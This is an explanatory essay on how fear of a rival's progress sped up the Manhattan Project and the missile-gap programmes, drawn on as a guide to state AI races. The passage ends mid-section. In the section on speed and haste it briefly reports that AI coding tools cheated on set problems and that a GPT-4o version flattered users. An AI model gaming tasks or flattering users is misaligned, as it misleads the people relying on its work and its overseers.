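# How fear of a rival's progress hurries state weapons and AI projects

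## What does it mean for fear of a rival to hurry a state project?

Governments have more than once rushed to build a weapon because they believed an enemy would soon have it. The United States began its wartime atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. In the late 1950s it hurried to field intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. It feared a Soviet lead in these missiles, which politicians called the "missile gap." Both fears were mistaken, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* recounts.

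Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A country could in principle end the first race at home by merging its companies into one government-run project, but the second would continue. Would fear of the rival state then be enough to bring back the pressure to hurry? The older weapons projects offer some evidence, but interpreting it requires being clear about what it would mean for fear to have hurried them.

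### Progress, belief, claims and pace

Unlike runners in a race, states that build weapons in secret mostly cannot see how far their rivals have got, so four things need separate names. A rival's actual progress is how far its project has got, which outsiders often learn only years later. Its perceived progress is how far decision-makers on the other side believe it has got. Public claims about its progress include the rival's own boasts, a senator's speech or a leak to a newspaper. The fourth is the pace of one's own project.

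Any of these can differ from the others. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing the bomb and missile projects with AI, cites this as a bluff. Robert McNamara, who became US secretary of defence in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he needed only three or four weeks in office to conclude that the United States was the stronger side. For a time, then, much of the public argument still rested on a belief that the man in charge of American missiles did not hold.

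A rival's progress affects leaders' decisions only through what they believe about it. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Karl Mueller applies this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress towards AGI matter more for stable relations between states than the real rate does.

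Public claims are a poor guide to either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the idea of an AI race with China to argue against regulation at home, and they can make that argument without consulting the latest intelligence. A rival may also have reasons to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that a convincing fake could lead other countries to pursue abilities that nobody can achieve.

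### From a signal to a skipped check

Fear of a rival reaches a state project's researchers in stages. The first stage is a signal, such as a weapons test, a defector's story or a boast. The Soviet Union supplied two in 1957, with its first successful ICBM test in August and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October. Signals like these are often genuine, but they don't show how many missiles will follow or how soon, so intelligence analysts have to estimate that.

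Analysts usually give their estimate as a range, which depends on guesses about the rival's intentions as well as on what has been observed. In a late 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara projected a Soviet force of 800 to 1,100 ICBMs, up from 500 to 800 in the previous year's estimate. He expected the top of the range if Moscow chose to match the American force in numbers, and the bottom if it preferred quality.

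Planners must then pick a point in the range, and they have a good reason to pick the frightening end, because underestimating an enemy could lose a war, while overestimating one wastes money. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) states the rule openly. Security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case", and this applies to the enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities. Planners who follow this rule no longer base the decision on their best estimate. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seriously trying to acquire the means to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep up its forces whatever the answer.

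When a state plans for the worst case, the earliest date by which a rival might have a weapon becomes its deadline. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts expect a rival to have a weapon in three to eight years, most likely six, and that the state's own project needs five years with all its tests. If the rival takes six years, the state finishes a year ahead. If the rival takes three, the state finishes two years late. Now suppose the analysts lose a good source and widen their range to between two and ten years. The deadline moves forward by a year simply because the analysts know less, although nobody has learned that the rival is any closer.

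In the final step, a manager makes up the missing years by shortening or skipping a check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might go as far as accepting a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Losing control here means ending up with an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can stop. This is a conjecture about officials who have not yet faced the choice.

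There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave at this end of the chain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback on winning or drawing the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

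Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but less reliably. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it appears to hold only for players whose own last choice had been safe.

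Volunteers playing a game differ greatly from a cabinet, but the more important difference here is that the players could see what their opponent had just done. The experiment tests how people respond to a rival they can observe. It leaves out the signal of a rival's progress and the estimate based on it, which is where the fears about German bombs and Soviet missiles went wrong.

### The security dilemma

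Neither side has to want a war for this to happen. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them gather power to feel safe, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst".

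Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built a line to the district of Seistan, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. That was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the balance favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentions the possibility of neither side building. It also describes a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive, though a Russian officer could have made the same argument with the names exchanged.

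Officials can understand the dilemma without escaping it. McNamara wrote in another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, "as we do theirs".

Scholars disagree about how strongly the security dilemma pushes states to compete. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete. Jervis thinks its strength varies, depending most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive coming second can wait for better evidence. Jervis cites the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the first atomic bombs. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet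 lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Fear of a rival combines a belief about how close the rival is with a belief about how bad it would be to lose, and the two can vary separately. Many who fear a Chinese lead in AI think losing would be very bad because they expect whoever gets AGI first to gain a decisive advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. Fearon argues that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence, so a state with nuclear weapons would remain extremely hard to conquer, and the United States therefore has less reason to take extreme measures for fear that China will get there first. If Fearon is right, even an accurate report that China was ahead would justify less hurry than the hydrogen bomb's advocates demanded.

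### Watching a company and watching a state

A company that fears a competitor can usually buy the competitor's product and test it. It cannot see unreleased work, but every release gives it a chance to correct its beliefs. A secret state weapons project sells nothing, so foreigners learn about it largely from satellites, intercepted messages, spies and defectors. Only a few officials see this material, and correcting a mistaken belief may take years.

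AI falls somewhere between the two. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, stresses how little outsiders can see of progress in AI. They can count nuclear missiles, but AI progress sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects an intermediate degree of transparency, because advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and companies and countries can already make informed estimates of each other's computing power. He concedes that these estimates don't show who really controls a given data centre, what its owner uses it for, or how good the algorithms are, which determines how much a developer gets from each chip. A government might therefore have a fair idea of its rival's computing power but a poor one of what the rival has built with it.

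Racing is likely to make a rival's progress harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy, and a state that plans for the worst case will set an earlier deadline when its estimate of the rival's progress is less certain. This is a problem for any plan to merge a country's AI companies, because the merger would remove the domestic competitors, whose products are easiest to inspect, and leave the foreign rival, whose work is hardest to see.

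### Speed and haste

A project can be fast without being careless, because extra money lets teams try several designs at once and high priority gets them materials and staff ahead of everyone else. A sprint is a state project given exceptional money and priority so that it reaches a capability as soon as possible. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?*. Haste is the narrower case in which a project gives up time, checks or safety margins to go faster than it would if nobody feared a rival.

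Whether a sprint is hasty also doesn't depend on whether the fear behind it is correct. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article allows that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do no great harm. Skipping a test is no safer when the rival really is close.

Speed and haste are harder to tell apart than to define, as a commercial case in Brundage's chapter shows. By 2025, AI companies were reporting external tests of new models that lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that some of the change came from better-organised safety work, which would be speed without haste. But if that were the whole explanation, companies should have been fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users,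 and AI coding tools reportedly cheated on the problems people set them. These failures suggest haste but don't prove it, because more capable models in wider use could show more faults even if testing were as thorough as before.

### Three tests for the historical cases

Decision-makers' statements that they acted because of a rival are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, because a foreign threat is a convenient argument for something an official wants anyway. Private papers from the time are stronger evidence than speeches, and both are stronger than memoirs. Records that never mentioned the rival would seriously weaken the claim that fear set the pace.

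If fear of a rival is driving a project, good news about the rival ought to slow it down, at least once the news has reached the people in charge. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites two large classified studies of the Cold War that looked for this kind of link. The first, a RAND study completed in 1973, found that each superpower's responses to the other were episodic and sluggish. The second, a history commissioned by the US defence secretary and finished in 1981, found them slow, selective and rarely imitative. Costlow and colleagues are arguing for more freedom in American nuclear planning, and they accept that states do react to each other to some extent. Their evidence also concerns the size and make-up of whole arsenals over decades, so it is weaker evidence about a single project to reach a new weapon first. It does show that the link shouldn't be assumed.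 A project that doesn't slow after good news may still have begun in fear, and continued because by then it had contracts, staff and new purposes.

Fear of a rival hurries a state project only if the project would have gone more slowly without it. Costlow and colleagues report that Soviet officials, interviewed after the Cold War, said the main cause of their country's build-up was the Military Industrial Commission's effort to keep weapons development and production steady. An American observer could easily have read the same build-up as a response to Washington. On the American side, *Are you really in a race?* roughly estimates that fear may have brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. Both estimates assume that Washington would not have rushed unless alarmed scientists and analysts had pressed for it. That assumption can be challenged in both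 cases, because the United States was fighting a world war when it built the bomb, and missile technology would have kept improving in the 1950s without any talk of a missile gap.

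## Did fear of a German bomb set the pace of the Manhattan Project?

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the Manhattan Project without credible reports of a German uranium project. He argues that without that threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. The wartime papers support this fairly well for 1942, when Washington decided to build the factories, but much less well for 1945, when the project was running at full speed even though its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb.

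### A frightening letter and a small budget

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its atoms had split. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Germany that summer, helped explain the result. Splitting an atom, or fission, releases energy and frees neutrons that can split more atoms. With enough of the right material in one place, this chain reaction can cause an explosion.

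The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, was in New York by 1939. He lacked the reputation to reach a president, so he wrote a letter to Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had begun research. Part of the evidence it gave was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

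Roosevelt took the letter as a warning about Germany. Alexander Sachs, who met him to discuss it, recalled Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", a remark quoted in *FDR and the bomb* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2016). But this fear led to little spending at first. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, and the government's first grant was $6,000 for uranium oxide. *The Principal Uncertainty*, Vincent Houghton's (2013) history of American atomic intelligence, cites an estimate that Washington had spent only about $300,000 on fission by November 1941, more than two years after the letter.

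The push for a larger American effort came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, figured out in a few days how a bomb could work. It would use fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. American physicists took longer to see this. As Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, an American committee was still describing bombs based on slow neutrons in May 1941. By then a British committee was close to concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the British told American scientists that Germany might already be on the way to building one. Roosevelt approved a larger research effort on 9 October 1941.

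So Washington had known about the German danger for two years before it spent serious money, which it did after coming to believe in 1941 that a bomb could be built at all. Houghton finds the same pattern in the first half of 1942, when American physicists lowered their estimate of the critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. They also raised the expected force of the explosion from 600 to 2,000 tons of TNT and thought they might save six months in producing the material. Because they assumed that the Germans could do whatever they themselves could do, each American success made a German success seem more likely, even without fresh news from Germany.

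### What officials wrote about a German lead

In mid-June 1942 Roosevelt's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, asked him to move the bomb project from research to production. In their report, Bush and the chemist James Conant predicted that a bomb would be ready by early 1944. Roosevelt approved by scrawling "VB OK FDR" on the cover letter. Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant never said in the report whether the bomb was meant to deter an enemy or to attack one.

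Letters from the same weeks discuss Germany much more openly. On 22 June Arthur Compton, the physicist then leading the bomb research, wrote to Bush about plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew about making it, Compton warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before he expected an American bomb. He did not see how the United States could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or Allied attacks delayed them.

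Four days later the chemist Harold Urey gave Bush an estimate of when Germany could be separating uranium-235. Urey thought it "unsafe to assume" that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. If the Germans had started a year earlier, and a separation plant took two years to get going, a German plant would be running by the summer of 1943. The head start was the only part of this calculation that concerned Germany itself, and it was also an assumption.

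The reports the Americans did have were poorly sourced. On 1 June Szilard passed on a story that the Germans had "got a chain reaction going", which a friend had heard from the son of a German physicist. By 15 July Compton was telling Conant of "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, and estimating how soon Germany could drop radioactive material on British factories. This may well have been Szilard's rumour, which sounded firmer because it had been passed on. Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who later led the search for the German project, recalled that some scientists in Chicago expected a radioactive attack on Christmas Day and sent their families to the country.

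In December 1942 Bush told the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff that "almost no real information is available" about German work. He said in the same report Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

These are private papers from the time, so they are good evidence that the project's leaders believed in a German lead. They are weaker evidence of why Roosevelt approved the production programme. Compton and Urey were writing just after his approval, and they were asking Bush for an intelligence effort against Germany. Compton did call the danger even more imminent than he had supposed a month earlier, so the fear was older than the approval. But the physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, describes the Allies as expanding their programme because nuclear weapons might prove decisive in a long war. That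 would have been a reason to hurry even without a German bomb project.

### How the project bought time

The army took over bomb production in the summer of 1942. General Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command in September. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work best, so the project pursued several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it eventually had three plants for separating uranium-235, each using a different method. At Hanford, Washington, it built reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. Popp and colleagues put the cost at about $1.2 billion for Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford. Pursuing several methods at once was expensive, but it did not in itself require anyone to skip a test.

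Building the plants before pilot work had finished was closer to haste. Workers broke ground for Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant in February 1943, six months before its first experimental unit ran. The plant's magnet coils needed so much metal that the project borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. The first production unit started in November and was very inefficient.

The gaseous diffusion plant had an even riskier schedule. It was designed to pump uranium gas through metal membranes with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter uranium-235 would pass through slightly more often. Almost 20,000 people were building it by April 1944, but problems making the membranes delayed the first gas until January 1945. The government began acquiring land at Hanford in February 1943, only two months after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain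 reaction and most of a year before a larger pilot reactor ran at Oak Ridge.

Groves therefore required officers to report to him immediately any problem they thought might delay the project by 24 hours or more.

People who believe their project is behind can also try to slow their rival. Groves pressed for attacks on the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which supplied Germany with heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps a uranium reactor run. Norwegian commandos sent by Britain wrecked the plant's heavy-water cells in February 1943, but the Germans had repaired them by April. In November, 140 American bombers attacked the plant, and the Germans decided to move production to Germany.

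### What Germany had decided

The German project that Groves was trying to beat had never got beyond laboratory research. The German army's ordnance office had taken over uranium research when war broke out in September 1939. In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, orders went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The ordnance office, under General Emil Leeb, decided to return the uranium research to the Reich Research Council, which had first organised it.

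In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead. Houghton gives Hitler a larger part in the decision, writing that he knew nothing of the American and British programmes, concluded that atomic weapons would come too late for the current war, and concentrated money on rockets. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for Germany's whole wartime nuclear programme, against 2 billion for the V-2.

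The scientists gave their own explanation in August 1945, when the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent, said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. His close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Another of the ten, Erich Bagge, privately said it was absurd to claim this of the whole group. Walker treats Weizsäcker's claim as the beginning of a legend that the scientists built up after the war.

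Historians still argue about how hard the Germans tried. Walker thinks the answer depends on what "try" means, since the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, while the state never made an industrial effort. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists. They find no German counterpart to the calculation by Frisch and Peierls and no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235. They think it is wrong to say that a German bomb programme failed, because nobody started one. Both sides agree that Germany had no industrial bomb programme for the Americans to race against.

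German and American reactor experiments were roughly level until about the middle of 1942. Teams in Leipzig and Chicago both saw neutrons multiply that spring and summer, although the Chicago team had far more material. As Reed notes, the two governments then took opposite courses. The American government feared a rival and built factories, while the German government, which apparently had no inkling of the American effort, concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war.

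The contrast between the American and German projects is perhaps the best evidence that fear made a difference, but the two countries also differed in other ways. The American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's, and no enemy was bombing the uranium plants in Tennessee. Popp and colleagues believe that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means in any case.

### Early doubts

Some people on the Allied side suspected fairly early that Germany was not rushing to build a bomb. Peierls studied German physics journals for the first few years of the war and concluded there was "no crash program". In August 1942 he and another refugee physicist, Klaus Fuchs, surveyed about six months of German publications and found mostly minor matters.

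Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) goes further, arguing that Britain knew by the summer of 1942 that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses, which pointed to experimental work, and failed to tell the Americans. This is popular history, and the delivery addresses for one material are weak evidence about a whole programme. In Houghton's more cautious account, the British knew about the German scientists and raw materials and kept looking for signs of the large industrial effort that would connect them, without finding any.

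The Americans read German journals too, but interpreted them differently. Prominent German scientists were publishing on subjects that American censors had banned from print, such as isotope separation, the sorting of uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The analysts decided that the articles were a trick to make the Allies think Germany had given up on a bomb. They also heard a good deal about German rockets and almost nothing about uranium, and took the silence as a sign of exceptional secrecy, so neither openness nor silence could reassure them.

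When a newly published German paper on uranium suggested that its authors were far behind, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, warned in March 1944 that this might be "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". Popp and colleagues think that experienced scientists could have learned a fair amount from such papers, but they accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated them as proof.

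The doubts did little to calm the people in charge. In June 1943 Roosevelt asked Bush how the Germans were getting on. Bush replied that he did not really know and that there was still concern about being behind.

### What the Alsos mission found

Groves, who took control of atomic intelligence in September 1943, decided the only way to be sure of Germany's progress was to send people to look. The Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany. It questioned physicists and seized papers and uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes the early answers as encouraging but inconclusive. Two Italian physicists guessed that Germany would need at least ten years. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in whose laboratory German scientists had worked, said they had "made little progress",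 but many of the Americans did not entirely trust him.

The mission found much stronger evidence at the University of Strasbourg in November 1944. Goudsmit, by then its scientific chief, learned nothing from the captured German scientists, but they had left many papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. According to HistoryNet, the papers showed that Germany had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction in a reactor. The Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in any reasonable time".

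Major Robert Furman, Groves's assistant for Alsos intelligence, was one of the few people who received this news. The Rider Institute's document collection *Advanced Creations in Nuclear Engineering* (2025) includes an appraisal of the German position and the Strasbourg mission that two officials sent him on 8 January 1945. Most scientists on the project had no regular way to hear such news, because Groves kept them to their own tasks and discouraged them from thinking about anyone else's.

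Alsos confirmed the Strasbourg findings in April 1945, when it reached the towns of Hechingen and Haigerloch in south-western Germany. Heisenberg's group had built its last reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved more than two years earlier. It contained about 1.4 tonnes of heavy water, while the first American heavy-water reactor, which started in May 1944, contained over six tonnes.

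That same month an Alsos party found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of what Germany had seized in Belgium in 1940. Groves wrote to General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that the capture "would seem to remove definitely any possibility" of a German bomb in this war. If he meant it, he had still thought a German bomb slightly possible for five months after Strasbourg.

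Todd Rider disputes this account. The Rider Institute (2024) collects reports of German nuclear test explosions in 1944 and 1945 and argues that bombing and German clean-ups removed evidence from important sites, though it acknowledges that the explosions may not have been nuclear. Specialists have not accepted these claims. Popp and colleagues consider it beyond question that Alsos found no trace of even the first stages of bomb development, and Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, dismisses a similar story about a "Nazi nuclear bunker".

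### Did the work slow down?

The project did not ease off in the winter of 1944–45, though it should have if fear of Germany had still been setting the pace. In late December 1944, about a month after Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, Groves gave Roosevelt a report that predicted a weapon for early August 1945. The United States dropped the first one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Earlier forecasts had slipped badly, from early 1944 in the report that Roosevelt approved to January 1945 in Bush's briefing a year later. So the project missed its dates when its leaders most feared Germany and met them once that fear had gone, presumably because the engineers had by then solved the worst technical problems. Oppenheimer told a government security hearing in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb.

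Hardly any scientists left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, is the well-known exception. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944.

The others carried on mainly because of Japan. The target had changed gradually, starting long before Strasbourg. Arjun Makhijani (2003) traces the change to a meeting on 5 May 1943, when the committee overseeing the project first discussed targets. Its members favoured the Japanese fleet, partly because they thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode.

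A month later Bush tried to explain to Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". On 23 April 1945 Groves assured the secretary of war, in a memorandum that appears in IEER's *Always the Target*, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The word "always" is doubtful, because by Groves's own later account Roosevelt had asked him only four months earlier whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany.

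The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein, who writes that the project's goal moved from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On this view, a scientist such as Szilard, who campaigned for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945, had kept the same position while the project's purpose changed.

Japan was an enemy, but the Americans did not see it as a competitor for the bomb. Houghton reports that their intelligence officers made no significant effort to find a Japanese project. They believed that Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough qualified physicists. In 1945 the Americans hurried much more to end the war than out of fear that another country would build a bomb first.

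The Soviet Union was more of a rival. From February 1945, the Alsos mission also had to keep German scientists and nuclear materials out of Soviet hands. On 15 March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it before the Soviets.

Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge of the project. This was convenient testimony at the height of the Cold War, but Rotblat remembered him saying much the same over dinner in March 1944. The Soviet Union also influenced the date of the first test, code-named Trinity. President Harry Truman was to meet Stalin at the Potsdam conference from 17 July 1945 and wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. The test took place on 16 July, and Oppenheimer later spoke of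 the great pressure to finish before the meeting. A working bomb would strengthen Truman's negotiating position whether or not he believed a Soviet bomb was close.

The failure to slow down doesn't show that the fear of 1942 was a pretext. When Goudsmit opened the Strasbourg files, the first Hanford reactor had already started, and the workforce had peaked at about 125,000 several months earlier. The project had also begun work on another uranium separation plant in mid-1944. Popp and colleagues argue that cost and momentum alone had by then ruled out stopping. The Pacific war was also still going on.

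Fear of Germany is therefore a good explanation, though not the only one, for Washington's decision to build a bomb industry in 1942 instead of waiting until after the war. It does little to explain the project's speed in the last nine months, when American leaders wanted to end the war and impress the Soviet Union.

### Was the 1942 decision right on what was then known?

*Are you really in a race?* calls the American rush to build a bomb a mistake, because Germany was not rushing to build one. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Groves as saying that, until the Americans had positive knowledge to the contrary, they had to assume Germany had a programme with the full support of its government and industry. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he said.

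Houghton, writing with hindsight, also calls the fear reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission. Heisenberg had toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down repeated job offers and gone home. Germany had since captured the only large heavy-water plant in Europe and a great deal of Belgian uranium. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist who had directed the leading physics institute in Berlin, reported in 1940 that practically everyone in Germany who understood atomic physics was going in and out of the building. Hitler would have controlled any German bomb, and Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler would not have hesitated to use one on England.

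Most of these facts concerned what Germany could do and gave little evidence of what it was doing. Still, with Hitler as the enemy, it was sensible to treat the capability as a threat. Popp and colleagues lend this some support. They think Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940, and even then with a very low probability of success.

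Their date implies that the danger was greatest in 1940, when the United States was spending very little. It also implies that by June 1942, when Compton imagined German bombs falling within eighteen months, it was too late for Germany to build one in time to change the war.

The Americans' delay in checking is harder to defend. If a government acts on an assumption until it has "positive knowledge to the contrary", it needs to look for that knowledge, and for the first year the American search was amateurish. Bush's office tried to find German bomb plants by looking for unusual demand for electricity, and gave up when it found that Germany had power to spare. The physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf proposed kidnapping Heisenberg during a visit to Switzerland, with Weisskopf taking part. The military turned the idea down, and Weisskopf later called it harebrained.

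The established intelligence agencies had few people who understood nuclear physics, and the project was so secret that its leaders were reluctant to tell the agencies what to look for. Groves did not take over the search for German bomb work until fifteen months after Roosevelt had approved the production programme, and the Alsos mission did not reach France until August 1944. By the time Goudsmit had an answer about the German bomb, the production plants had been built and Japan had become the target.

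## How did the missile gap arise, and what did it speed up?

From late 1957 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs ready to fire, but in mid-1961 it had four. By then fear of a missile gap had helped speed up American missile and bomber programmes. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its leaders had learned that they were ahead.

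### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

The alarm began when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American analysts had been closer to the truth before these events. In March 1957, the CIA acknowledged in *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that "positive intelligence is minimal". According to the historian John Prados, speaking in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the agency thought in early 1957 that the Soviet Union might have one or a few missiles ready in 1961, which was nearly right.

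After Sputnik the forecasts rose sharply. They appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which give the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies and note any dissents. On 12 November the agencies issued the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957). Its main forecast, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's collection on the missile gap, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it ran a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, in 1961.

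That autumn, a secret report made the numbers more alarming. It came from a government-appointed committee under Rowan Gaither, a former head of the Ford Foundation. The United States relied mainly on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers, which were kept at a limited number of unprotected airfields. The Gaither Report warned that a surprise missile attack could destroy so many bombers on the ground that the country could no longer retaliate in strength. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that the committee named a year of maximum danger, which he believed was 1961.

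### Where the figure of 500 came from

The estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs came from an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many, estimated future production from the factory's floor space, and helped produce a forecast of 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, which became known as the bomber gap. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The CIA and the Air Force were still arguing when Sputnik was launched, which allowed them to agree that Moscow had chosen missiles instead. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

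### How the forecasts fell

In December 1957 the CIA (1957) and the other intelligence agencies issued a special estimate that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten entered service, and 500 after two or at most three years. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* dates the 500 to between mid-1960 and mid-1962. An internal review, the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. Analysts moved the dates later over the next two years, but only gradually.

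They made a larger change in an estimate they approved in February 1960, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They now focused on launchers, the equipped sites from which crews could fire missiles, and tried harder to judge what Moscow meant to build as well as what it could build.

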